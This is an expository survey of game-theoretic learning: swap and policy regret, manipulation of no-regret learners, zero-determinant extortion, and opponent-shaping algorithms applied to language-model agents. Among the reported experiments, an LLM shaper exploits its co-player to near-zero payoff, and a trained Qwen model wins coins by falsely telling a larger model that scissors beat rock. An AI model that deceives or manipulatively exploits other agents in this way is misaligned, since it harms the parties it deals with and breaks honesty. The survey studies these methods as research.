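An optimizer's long-run payoff depends only on how often each pair of moves occurs. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) treats a learning algorithm as a *menu*, in which each item is a set of long-run frequencies that some opponent could bring about against it. The optimizer picks the item that gives it the highest payoff. In the game above, the menu of the learner that followed the best record included the item 50% (Top, Left), 5% (Bottom, Left) and 45% (Bottom, Right).

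An algorithm with no swap regret has a much smaller menu. It contains only the outcomes in which the optimizer plays one fixed mix and the learner best-responds, and averages of these outcomes. All no-swap-regret algorithms share this menu, and it is *minimal*, meaning that the menu of any no-regret algorithm that has swap regret contains all of these outcomes and more.

Removing items from the menu doesn't always help the learner, because an outcome that is good for the optimizer may also be good for the learner. But an algorithm with the shortest menu is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other algorithm does at least as well in the long run against every possible optimizer and better against some. For every algorithm whose swap regret grows in proportion to the length of the match, there is an optimizer against which a no-swap-regret algorithm would have earned more. Some standard algorithms,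 including the "follow the regularised leader" family, are not Pareto-optimal. Some algorithms with high swap regret are Pareto-optimal too, so the result doesn't identify a single best algorithm.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a no-regret learner can earn less than a learner with regret. Defecting always earns a point more than cooperating, so every no-regret learner ends up defecting in almost every round. An optimizer's best reply is to defect too, and both get about 1 point a round. Tit-for-tat has a regret of 1 point a round against a steady cooperator, since defecting would have earned 3 instead of 2. But it gives the optimizer a reason to cooperate, and both then get 2. The optimizer earns twice its Stackelberg value, and the learner also earns more than a no-regret learner would.

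### Private information and games with several moves

In many settings the learner knows something the optimizer doesn't. For instance, a bidder in a repeated auction knows what the item is worth to it that day. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues recount that Mark Braverman and others showed in 2018 how a seller can exploit a buyer who bids with a standard learning algorithm and take almost the whole gain from trade.

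Game theorists call games in which players have private information *Bayesian games*, and call that information the player's type. Mansour and colleagues show that running a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each type does not always protect a learner. They give simple games in which an optimizer still earns more than its Stackelberg value per round on average.

A strategy is now a plan with an action for each type, and the same mix of actions can come from different combinations of plans. Suppose a bidder bids high half of the time when the item is worth a lot to it and half of the time when it is worth little. It may be switching between "always high" and "always low", or between "high only when valuable" and "high only when not". Replacing one plan with a better one has different effects in the two cases, so swap regret no longer has a single meaning. The same problem arises in *sequential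 games* such as poker, where a player makes several moves in turn.

Researchers proposed several definitions of regret, but none of them both prevented manipulation and had fast algorithms. The strictest treats every plan, which assigns an action to each type, as a separate action. With 3 actions and 10 types, there are already 3¹⁰ = 59,049 plans. A looser definition, linear swap regret, has fast algorithms, but Mansour and colleagues show that keeping it low doesn't stop manipulation.

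Arunachaleswaran and colleagues defined *profile swap regret* by splitting the long-run frequencies of play into parts, in each of which the optimizer and the learner each play a fixed mix independently. The measure is the average amount by which the learner's mix falls short of a best response, using the split that makes this average smallest. In all these games, an algorithm is non-manipulable if and only if its average profile swap regret shrinks to zero. The minimality and Pareto-optimality results carry over too.

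Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also give an algorithm whose total profile swap regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, and whose computing time stays manageable as the game grows. Calculating the profile swap regret of a given transcript is NP-hard, however, so an agent can guarantee that this regret is low but has no fast way to measure it afterwards unless P = NP.

### How hard it is to plan the best manipulation

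A simple learning algorithm might be enough for an agent if finding a good way to manipulate it were hard enough. Deng and colleagues describe the optimizer's task against a mean-based learner as steering the learner through a space. The learner's position is the set of records of its actions. Each row the optimizer plays moves that position in a known direction, and the learner's choice depends on which region the position is in. They left open how to calculate the best route.

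*Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) studies zero-sum games against a learner using a version of exponential weights that adjusts continuously instead of round by round. The optimizer's best plan is a single fixed mix of actions, which it can calculate quickly. Its total gain over the value of the game is at most the logarithm of the number of learner actions, divided by the learning rate.

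Real algorithms adjust only between rounds, so an opponent can gain a little more by alternating between actions. In matching pennies, a matcher using exponential weights leans slightly toward heads after it sees heads. If the opponent alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads, the matcher shows heads 50.2% of the time when the opponent shows tails. With the learning rate set for 10,000 rounds, the opponent wins about 21 points in total, well below the 333 that the regret bound allows.

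The 2024 result for general-sum games concerns a learner that always plays the action with the best record. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can get within an arbitrarily small percentage of the best possible total against this learner in time polynomial in the size of the game, the length of the match and the required precision. The proof turns the problem of finding a route that visits every point of a network exactly once into a game of this kind.

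This result gives a learner only weak protection. The proof concerns short matches, where it is hard to tell whether the optimizer can win a point in every round or must miss at least one. It leaves open whether a nearly optimal plan for a long match is easy to find, and it doesn't cover exponential weights with a small learning rate. The optimizer also doesn't need the best plan. It can play Top for half of the match and Bottom for the other half, which takes no computation, or it can look for a good plan by training against copies of the learner.

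### Several learners facing one optimizer

In online marketplaces, many learners often face one strategic player, as when sellers with pricing algorithms face the owner of the platform. Some of the two-player results no longer hold in this setting, which can hurt the strategic player as well as the learners.

*Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives a game in which an optimizer has only one action, so its payoff depends on what two learners do. The learners earn 1 each if they coordinate, on either of two outcomes, and 0 if they don't. The optimizer gets 0 when they coordinate, 1 for one kind of failure and −1 for the other. Its average payoff is 0 in every Nash equilibrium between the learners. But two no-regret learners can repeat a three-round cycle in which they coordinate twice and then fail in the way that gives the optimizer −1, so its average is −1/3. Neither learner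 has any swap regret, because it would not have earned more by switching to its other action in all the rounds where it played a given one.

This cycle is a *correlated equilibrium*, in which the players' moves are coordinated as if by a shared signal, such as a traffic light. When every player has no swap regret, long-run play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. D'Andrea proves that an optimizer facing several no-swap-regret learners can guarantee only a weaker version of its Stackelberg value. This version assumes that the learners settle on the correlated equilibrium that is worst for the optimizer.

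*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that an optimizer can manipulate two learners even when neither has any swap regret. In the paper's example, all three players choose 0 or 1. Each learner scores a point by matching the optimizer, and the optimizer scores a point when the learners differ from each other.

If the optimizer tosses a coin in every round, one side will come up more often by chance, typically by about 100 in 10,000 tosses. Both learners see the same imbalance and lean the same way, so they differ less than half of the time. If the optimizer instead alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, neither side ever gets more than one ahead, so the learners stay close to 50–50 and differ about half of the time. The optimizer's guaranteed gain from alternating is only about a hundred-thousandth of a point per round, but this per-round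 advantage doesn't shrink as the match gets longer, so the learners are jointly manipulable.

Learners that shared a secret source of random numbers could act as one player, and the two-player results would apply. Collina and colleagues point out that competing sellers may not trust one another enough for this, and that regulators often restrict what competitors can share. Their alternative needs no secrets. Each learner must know the payoffs of all the learners, though not the optimizer's, and all must run the same procedure on the public history:

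1. Fix a target, made up of outcomes in which the optimizer plays one mix and the learners play a Nash equilibrium of the game that this mix creates among them, together with averages of such outcomes.
2. Keep a running total of the gap between actual play and the target.
3. In each round, imagine an optimizer whose only aim is to widen that gap, and compute a Nash equilibrium of the game between it and the learners.
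4. Play the learners' part of that equilibrium, then add to the total the difference between what the real optimizer did and what the imagined one would have done.

The imagined optimizer is playing its best response, so the real one can't widen the gap in its current direction. The distance between average play and the target is therefore at most √(2/T) after T rounds, or about 0.014 after 10,000 rounds. One further modification makes every outcome in the target available to an optimizer that repeats a fixed mix. With this change, the learners are jointly non-manipulable and each has no swap regret.

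A learner might abandon the procedure to gain an edge. Collina and colleagues therefore have each learner compare its payoffs with what it would expect if everyone followed the procedure. To make this comparison, each learner has to play at random part of the time, about one round in ten in a 10,000-round match. If the difference grows too large to be chance, the learner switches permanently to an ordinary no-swap-regret algorithm, which limits its own regret but does not protect the group.

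The procedure requires a Nash equilibrium in every round, which can be very hard to compute. Collina and colleagues prove that no faster method can work for all games. In their proof, two learners play an arbitrary two-player game, with payoffs that don't depend on the optimizer. The optimizer sees their mixed strategies before it moves. It can do nothing and get 0, or name a learner and one of that learner's actions and collect whatever the learner would have gained by switching to that action. The optimizer can therefore get more than 0 exactly when the learners are not at a Nash equilibrium.

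Learners that keep this optimizer's average profit near zero must therefore be close to a Nash equilibrium in most rounds, so running their algorithms and picking a round at random would usually find such a point. If the algorithms were fast, they would give a fast randomised method for every problem in the class PPAD, and few computer scientists think such a method exists. The problem can be easier in particular games. For repeated auctions of a single item, researchers already have efficient learning algorithms that a seller can't manipulate.

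### Policy regret

External and swap regret both measure how much more the agent could have earned by responding differently to the opponent's moves, with those moves held fixed. If the opponent reacts to what the agent does, these measures can miss the agent's most important mistake. An agent that always defects against tit-for-tat has no external regret, because defecting was the best reply to every move it saw. Over ten rounds it earns 12 points, while steady cooperation would have earned 20.

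*Policy regret* is how much more the agent would have earned by using the best fixed policy from the start, given how the opponent would have responded to that policy. The defector's policy regret over those ten rounds is 8 points.

No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) proves this with an adversary that remembers only the learner's first policy. The adversary knows the algorithm, so it knows which first policy is most likely. If the learner opens with that policy, the adversary keeps the learner's rewards low for the rest of the match, and otherwise it lets the learner earn high rewards. After the most likely opening, the learner can do no better than play its best response to the adversary's fixed behavior. Its external regret is then zero, but its policy regret grows in proportion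 to the length of the match.

The Prisoner's Dilemma gives a simple version. If the learner is more likely to open with cooperation, the adversary defects for ever after that opening and cooperates for ever after the other. A learner that opens with cooperation can then earn at most 1 a round, although always defecting would have earned 3. If the learner is more likely to open with defection, the adversary reverses the rule, and a learner that defects first earns 1 a round, although always cooperating would have earned 2. Randomising doesn't help much, because one of the two openings must have a probability of at least one half, and the adversary punishes that one. The learner can't discover its mistake either, because the adversary's response to the first move is permanent.

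Nguyen-Tang and Arora then ask which limits on the adversary make learning possible again. They study matches made up of many episodes of a *Markov game*, in which the players move through a series of states over several steps. The learner picks a policy for each episode, and the adversary responds to that policy and possibly to earlier ones.

| Limits on the adversary | What the learner can achieve |
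|---|---|
| None | Policy regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes |
| Remembers only a fixed number of recent policies | The number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the length of an episode |
| Also responds by a rule that never changes | The learner may have to try every policy it has |
| Also responds consistently | Policy regret grows only with the square root of the number of episodes |

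Limiting the adversary's memory isn't enough on its own, because an adversary with no memory can still switch between a few strategies in an arbitrary order. Requiring the adversary to follow a fixed rule isn't enough either, because the rule can be arbitrary. It might give the learner a low reward for every policy except one, and the adversary's responses to the others would give no clue to which one. The learner would have to search for it by trial and error, and with 10 states, 3 steps and 2 actions, there are 2³⁰ deterministic policies, or about a billion.

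If two of the learner's policies choose the same action in some state at some step, a *consistent* adversary responds to both in the same way there, whatever the policies do elsewhere. The learner then has only 3 × 10 × 2 = 60 responses to learn, and it can combine them to predict how the adversary would react to a policy the learner has never tried. Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that a self-interested opponent would normally behave this way, since arbitrary responses don't serve its goals.

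Against an adversary that remembers several policies, the learner must also change its policy rarely. After each change, the adversary keeps reacting to the old policy for a few episodes, so what the learner sees during those episodes is misleading. Tit-for-tat meets all of these limits, but grim trigger fails the memory limit because it punishes a single defection forever. The guarantee covers the number of episodes but not the computing time, because the algorithms choose each policy by searching through the whole set.

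If the adversary best-responds to the learner's current policy by some fixed rule, the learner's best fixed policy is the one it would commit to as Stackelberg leader. Policy regret then measures how far the learner falls short of its Stackelberg value. A learner with low policy regret steers its opponent by commitment, as the optimizer steered the no-regret learner.

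## Influencing how another agent learns

Tit-for-tat gives its co-player a reason to cooperate, which no fixed mix of moves can do in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that a player can use a similar rule, also based on the previous round, to keep most of the gains for itself.

### Extortion

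Suppose an agent cooperates with probability 5/7 if its co-player cooperated in the previous round, and always defects if its co-player defected. Each time the co-player cooperates, the co-player loses 1 point and has a 5/7 chance of getting 2 points back in the next round. That is worth 10/7 on average, so the co-player's net gain is 3/7 of a point. The agent gets 2 points and loses 5/7 on average when it responds, so it gains 9/7, three times as much.

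These gains keep the same proportion however the co-player plays. If the co-player cooperates in a fraction y of the rounds, in the long run the agent averages 1 + 9y/7 and the co-player averages 1 + 3y/7. The co-player does best by always cooperating, which gives it 10/7 (about 1.43) and the agent 16/7 (about 2.29). Press and Dyson call this *extortion*, and the ratio between the two players' gains over mutual defection, here 3, is the *extortion factor*.

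An extorter can demand more by returning cooperation less often:

| Chance of returning cooperation | Extorter's payoff against a steady cooperator | Co-player's payoff | Extortion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5/7 | 2.29 | 1.43 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | No surplus for the co-player |

At 0.5 the co-player gets 1 point a round whatever it does, so it has no reason to cooperate. By staying just above 0.5, an extorter can get as close as it likes to 2.5 points a round. Its Stackelberg value is 2.5 in the repeated game, compared with 1 in a single round.

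Extortion belongs to a larger family of strategies. Press and Dyson describe a strategy by four numbers, which are the agent's chances of cooperating after each possible outcome of the last round. They then write any weighted sum of the players' long-run payoffs as a ratio of two determinants. One column of the upper determinant depends only on the agent's own strategy, so the agent can choose its four numbers to make that determinant zero. This forces the relation

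α × (agent's average payoff) + β × (co-player's average payoff) + γ = 0

whatever the co-player does. Press and Dyson call these *zero-determinant strategies*.

A simpler argument leads to the same relation. For each outcome, the change in cooperation is the agent's chance of cooperating in the next round, minus 1 if it cooperated in this round. Over a long match this change averages zero, because the agent's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling. The table lists this change for each outcome under the 5/7 rule. A player's surplus is its payoff minus 1.

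| Outcome | Chance of cooperating next | Change | (Agent's surplus − 3 × co-player's surplus) ÷ 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 5/7 | −2/7 | −2/7 |
| Only the agent cooperates | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Only the co-player cooperates | 5/7 | 5/7 | 5/7 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns are identical, so the last column also averages zero. The agent's average surplus must therefore be three times the co-player's.

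With other weights, a player can fix the co-player's payoff at any level from 1 to 2. For example, an agent that cooperates with probability 3/4 after the co-player cooperates and 1/4 after the co-player defects holds the co-player to exactly 1.5. No player can fix its own payoff in this way. A longer memory doesn't help the co-player, because Press and Dyson prove that against an agent that remembers one round, every long-memory strategy has the same results as some one-round strategy.

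Extortion works only if the co-player gives in. Press and Dyson simulated a co-player that repeatedly made small changes to its strategy to raise its own score, against an extorter with a factor of 5 and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In all ten runs they show, the co-player ended up cooperating fully and earned 1.59 points a round, while the extorter earned 3.94. They had no proof that this happens from every starting point. A co-player that understands the strategy can refuse and defect until the extorter offers a fairer split. Against the 5/7 rule, the co-player loses 3/7 of a point a round by refusing, and the extorter loses 9/7. But if the extorter has permanently fixed its rule, refusing achieves nothing. People don't always refuse. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015) reports a long laboratory experiment in which a computer program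 playing against people earned more with an extortionate strategy than with a generous one.

### Why generosity spreads in populations

A *generous* strategy always returns cooperation and sometimes forgives defection. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability 1/7 after its co-player defects. Compared with mutual cooperation, each defection then costs the co-player 5/7 of a point and costs the agent 8/7. The co-player still does best by cooperating, but the agent never comes out ahead. The table shows each strategy's long-run payoff against the extorter above and against the generous strategy, if no one makes errors:

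| | Against an extorter | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| Extorter | 1 | 1.47 |
| Generous player | 1.16 | 2 |

When an extorter plays a generous player, the extorter scores 1.47 and the generous player 1.16. But whichever strategy a player meets, being generous earns more than extorting, so generosity spreads in a large population where players copy successful strategies. In a population of two, the extorter scores higher because it meets only the generous player.

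Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved a more general version for cases where payoff differences only weakly affect which strategies players copy. The only zero-determinant strategies that no other strategy can displace are generous, but not too generous. For rules like the one above in a population of 100, the chance of forgiving a defection must be above zero and below about one in five. In simulations, populations that started with extortion moved to generosity. When any strategy with a one-round memory could appear, populations spent over 100 times longer near these robust generous strategies than expected by chance.

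Extorters could avoid this fate by recognising one another and cooperating among themselves. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that this advantage would be short-lived, because other strategies would evolve to defeat the recognition. Extortion has better prospects when the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes inside it, according to *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012).

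An AI agent with many users is closer to the single-population case. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* that a widely adopted algorithm will often face copies of itself, and two copies of a fixed extorter get 1 point each. But generosity gives less protection against defection. The generous player above averages 6/7 of a point against constant defection, which is 1/7 below the security value of 1, so its exploitability is 1/7. The extorter's long-run average never falls below 1.

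### Looking one update ahead

Press and Dyson could work out their strategies by hand because the game is small. In *opponent shaping*, an agent learns to influence what a learning co-player learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first such method, LOLA. It assumes that the co-player is a naive learner, which improves its own payoff while treating everyone else as a fixed part of the environment.

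Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the adjustable numbers in the agent's and co-player's policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. A naive co-player changes its numbers by

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂,

where ∇₂V₂ is the direction in which changing θ₂ raises V₂ fastest and η is the step size. A naive agent would try to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its payoff against the co-player's current policy. A LOLA agent tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its payoff after the co-player's next update. For small steps, with δ as the agent's own step size, its update is

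Δθ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first term is the ordinary update. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how the agent's payoff depends on the co-player's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how changes in the agent's policy would change the co-player's next learning step. Together they push the agent toward policies that lead the co-player to learn in ways that raise the agent's payoff.

In a single Prisoner's Dilemma the second term is zero, because cooperating loses the co-player 1 point whatever the agent does. In the repeated game, suppose the agent returns cooperation with probability r, never cooperates after a defection, and faces a co-player that cooperates in a fraction y of the rounds. The agent's payoff is 1 + (2 − r)y and the co-player's is 1 + (2r − 1)y. The ordinary term is −y, which lowers r because returning less cooperation saves the agent points. The second term is 2η(2 − r), which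 raises r because a more reciprocal agent gives the co-player more reason to cooperate.

If r is 0.5, y is 0.2 and η is 0.4, the ordinary term is −0.2 and the other is +1.2, so the agent becomes more reciprocal. Once r is above 0.5, the co-player's own updates raise y. If y reaches 1, the ordinary term becomes −1 and the two terms cancel at r = 0.75. At that point the agent's surplus is 2.5 times the co-player's, so in this simplified version LOLA learns to extort.

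Foerster and colleagues used Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs that are exactly 3 points lower than the ones above. With the 3 points added back, their agents averaged:

| Pair | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| LOLA and naive | 1.72 | 1.46 |
| LOLA and LOLA | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| LOLA and second-order LOLA | 1.86 | 1.83 |

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents ended up playing tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for pairs of naive learners. In matching pennies, LOLA agents settled on playing heads and tails with equal probability, while naive learners never settled. Second-order LOLA, which assumes that its co-player uses LOLA, did no better than LOLA.

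These results come from agents that could calculate every derivative exactly. When they had to estimate the derivatives from batches of 4,000 games, the share of tit-for-tat fell to 66%. LOLA also needs the co-player's payoffs, learning rule and policy parameters. An agent without access to those parameters can fit a model to the co-player's moves, but this works less well. In the Coin Game, two agents move around a grid collecting red and blue coins, and an agent loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Naive learners took coins of either colour. LOLA agents picked their own colour about 80% of the time with access to the co-player's parameters and about 60% of the time with a fitted model.

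Two LOLA agents also misjudge each other, because each assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls this "arrogant" and points out that LOLA can move agents away from stable outcomes they have already reached. Later variants fix particular faults. According to *LOQA* (2024), COLA makes the two agents' assumptions consistent, and SOS blends LOLA with a more stable rule. All of these methods still need a lot of information about the co-player.

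### Shaping as a longer game

M-FOS, which Lu, Willi and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats the whole course of the co-player's learning as one long game instead of calculating the co-player's next update. In each turn of this long game, the agent chooses a policy for a whole episode of the ordinary game and collects the episode's payoff, and then the co-player updates. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the total payoff can teach the agent to accept a poor episode now if it makes the co-player more cooperative later. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes LOLA and M-FOS as rediscovering known game-theoretic strategies.

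M-FOS uses one agent to play and another to set the first one's policy, a design that is hard to scale up. SHAPER, which Khan and colleagues published in 2024, combines the two agents in a single recurrent network. The network's inputs describe what has happened in the current episode, and its memory carries over between episodes, so it can track how the co-player is changing.

Lee and colleagues show that timing matters in this longer game. Their method, DUOS, learns a rule that updates an agent's policy after each match using only the agent's own payoffs and record of play. They trained the rule to earn high payoffs over 100 matches against naive learners, copies of itself and two nearly constant strategies. After 50 matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds while the DUOS agent cooperated in 16.4%. When they replayed the matches with the agent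 using its final policy from the start, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The learner had been responding to the way the agent's policy changed, as the learner in the last section did when the optimizer first taught it a habit and then exploited it.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce shaping to a small change in the ordinary update. In reinforcement learning, an action's *advantage* is how much better it is than the agent's average from the same situation, counting later rewards. The ordinary update makes actions with positive advantages more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage at time t with

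A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ (Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) A²ₜ.

- A¹ₜ is the agent's own advantage, which the ordinary update would use alone.
- The sum in brackets adds up the agent's past advantages. The discount factor γ is below 1, so recent rounds count for more. The sum is positive if the agent has been doing better than expected.
- A²ₜ is the co-player's advantage from the current round.
- β sets how strongly the agent shapes. At β = 0 the update is the ordinary one.

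The extra term makes actions that help the co-player more likely if recent play has gone well for the agent, and less likely if it has gone badly. Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and the agent's advantage was +1 in each of the last two rounds. The sum in brackets is then 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. If cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for the co-player, the adjusted advantage is −1 + 0.9 × 1.71 × 2, or about +2.1, so the agent learns to cooperate more in such situations. If the last two advantages had been −1 instead, the adjusted advantage would be about −4.1, and the agent would learn to cooperate less. Agents that Duque and colleagues trained this way in the Prisoner's Dilemma learned a policy close to tit-for-tat.

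The derivation assumes that the co-player is learning to maximise its own return and chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the return it expects from that action. The agent's policy affects these expected returns, and therefore the co-player's choices. Writing out that effect, with some simplification, gives the extra term. Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's update has a similar form under certain conditions, and that the extra term is zero when both agents are at a Nash equilibrium. The method needs no second derivatives, but during training it needs an estimate of the co-player's advantages, which requires information about the co-player's rewards.

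### One language model shaping another

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapts the longer-game approach to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. The shaper's memory is kept in its prompt, which contains the last round's outcome and a running count of all outcomes so far. A trial is five episodes of 20 rounds. The co-player, a naive learner, updates its weights after every episode, while the shaper updates only at the end of the trial, to increase its total reward across the trial. Both start as copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, and each move is a single token.

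After training, each pair played 100 games. The table shows average rewards per round, with two naive learners for comparison:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a shaper that values mutual cooperation most | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

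In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper left its co-player less than extortion would. An extorter has to leave its co-player more than the 1 point of mutual defection, or the co-player has no reason to cooperate. Here the co-player got 0.10 and cooperated anyway. The shaper began by cooperating often, cut back sharply, held steady for a while to keep the co-player cooperating, and then slowly withdrew the rest. Always defecting would have guaranteed the co-player 1 point a round. Perhaps it didn't learn this because a model that almost always cooperates rarely tries defecting, so it gets little evidence that defecting scores better. In matching pennies, the co-player lost almost every round, though tossing a coin would have guaranteed it an average of 0.

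Shaping also worked whether the co-player started out more or less cooperative. The shaper's longer record of play doesn't explain the results, because Garcia Segura and colleagues found that giving one of two naive learners a summary of past play did not by itself produce effective shaping.

In the Stag Hunt, shaping benefited both agents. Without a shaper, 90% of runs ended with both agents settling for the smaller prize, while every run with a shaper ended with both hunting the stag. The experiments used one small model, a fixed list of moves and five training runs per game, so they show that language models can shape each other but not how large models would fare in open conversation.

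### Ordinary training makes models greedy

Language models learn a good deal about cooperation from human text, so they might cooperate without special training. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether this cooperation survives ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models to maximise their own rewards against copies of themselves in three repeated games. The first was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the moves called A and B to hide which game it was. In the second, two players divide several kinds of items whose values both can see.

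The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. In each round, two players privately draw rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange one message each and then simultaneously say how many of ten coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they get coins in proportion to their requests. If both ask for all ten, each gets five coins, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5 per player. If the winner takes all ten, the average is 50.

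Every model in every game ended up greedy. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models told each other their hands honestly and then asked for all the coins. Greedy training also produced agents that could exploit stronger models. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B set to think only briefly. The smaller model learned to claim, for example, that scissors beat rock, so it should get the coins, and the larger model accepted this.

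The researchers then trained the same Qwen model with Advantage Alignment. Two changes made this workable for language models. The first estimates an action's advantage by comparing games that share the same random events, such as the same hands, so that differences in reward come from the players' choices. The second has the model play some of its games against earlier versions of itself. The table shows average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split:

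| Training | Against itself | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both players' rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Training on the sum of rewards produces agents that cooperate almost perfectly with each other but lose heavily to a greedy agent. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperate somewhat less, but against a greedy agent they score only 1.3 points less than another greedy agent would. When Piche and colleagues trained new agents to earn as much as possible against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the new agents learned to cooperate. Prompting an untrained model to reciprocate worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not reliably in the other two games.

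Removing the shaping term returned every run to greedy play in all three games, even with the earlier versions kept as training partners. The full method isn't reliable either, since two of its eight training runs ended up greedy. When the researchers applied the same settings to another model, Olmo3 7B, without tuning them, all three runs broke down and the model began producing malformed output.

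### Cooperation from mutual extortion

Advantage Alignment builds reciprocity into the update rule. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) instead got cooperation with ordinary training by changing whom the agents trained against. Their agents were small recurrent networks that played 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma games, with each payoff 1 point lower than those above. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a simple fixed strategy, which had random probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome. The agents had to infer from the moves which kind of co-player they faced.

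Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other. The researchers explain this with a mechanism that some of them had described in earlier work, and they tested its steps separately:

1. They trained agents only against the fixed strategies. These agents learned to identify a strategy during a game and switch to the best response. They adapted through the record of play, with no change to their weights.
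2. They froze one of these adaptive agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it. An agent that best-responds to whatever it sees will cooperate with an extorter, because cooperating pays more than defecting.
3. They trained two extorters against each other. Each one's demands made cooperation more profitable for the other, and both became more cooperative, first within games and then through updates to their weights.

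Step 3 depends on both agents learning. Two fixed copies of the 5/7 extorter would cooperate less and less until both always defected. But a learning agent facing an extorter gains 3/7 of a point for each extra act of cooperation, so its updates push it to cooperate more. When two learning extorters play each other, both learn to cooperate.

Two further experiments support this account. In one, the researchers told each agent which fixed strategy it faced, or that it faced another learner, so it had no need to infer its co-player's strategy during the game. In the other, they trained agents only against another learner, without the fixed strategies, so the agents met too little variety to learn how to make that inference. The agents ended up defecting in both experiments. Because they did not adapt during play, other agents could not extort them, and so there was no pressure toward cooperation.

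The last section described the opposite aim, designing learners that no opponent could steer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an extorter can get nothing from a no-regret learner, but a co-player that wants to cooperate can't either. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained became cooperative because others could exploit them.

The evidence is strongest for Weis and colleagues' model-based training method, in which the agent simulates future rounds with a network that predicts the game. With a standard reinforcement learning method, mixed training also led to cooperation, but in the third step some pairs of extorters first cooperated and then fell back to defection. Weis and colleagues suggest that the same process could make language models cooperative, since these models already adapt to what is in their prompts and train on many kinds of text, but they did not test this. The models that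 Piche and colleagues trained against copies of themselves became greedy, though those models had no mixed pool of fixed strategies to adapt to.

### When the co-player isn't the one expected

A shaper can do badly if it is wrong about how its co-player learns. Lee and colleagues ran a tournament of shaping methods in several games, including Chicken. SHAPER and M-FOS, which had trained against naive learners, had learned to drive straight and wait for the other player to swerve. DUOS didn't yield to them, so they mostly crashed. On a scale where the best entrant scored 1 and the worst 0, M-FOS scored 0 and SHAPER 0.03, while the naive learner scored 0.87. SHAPER and M-FOS also did worst against copies of themselves.

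LOLA makes an even narrower assumption, since its update is only correct for a naive learner with a known step size. Deployed language models may not change their weights in response to a match, in which case there is no update to steer. Their behaviour still changes with the contents of their prompts, and Weis and colleagues' extorters exploited this. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) also tries to influence this kind of change, by calculating how an agent's actions will change the co-player's beliefs over several steps. In games where players have hidden roles, its results depended heavily on how accurately the agent estimated future rewards.

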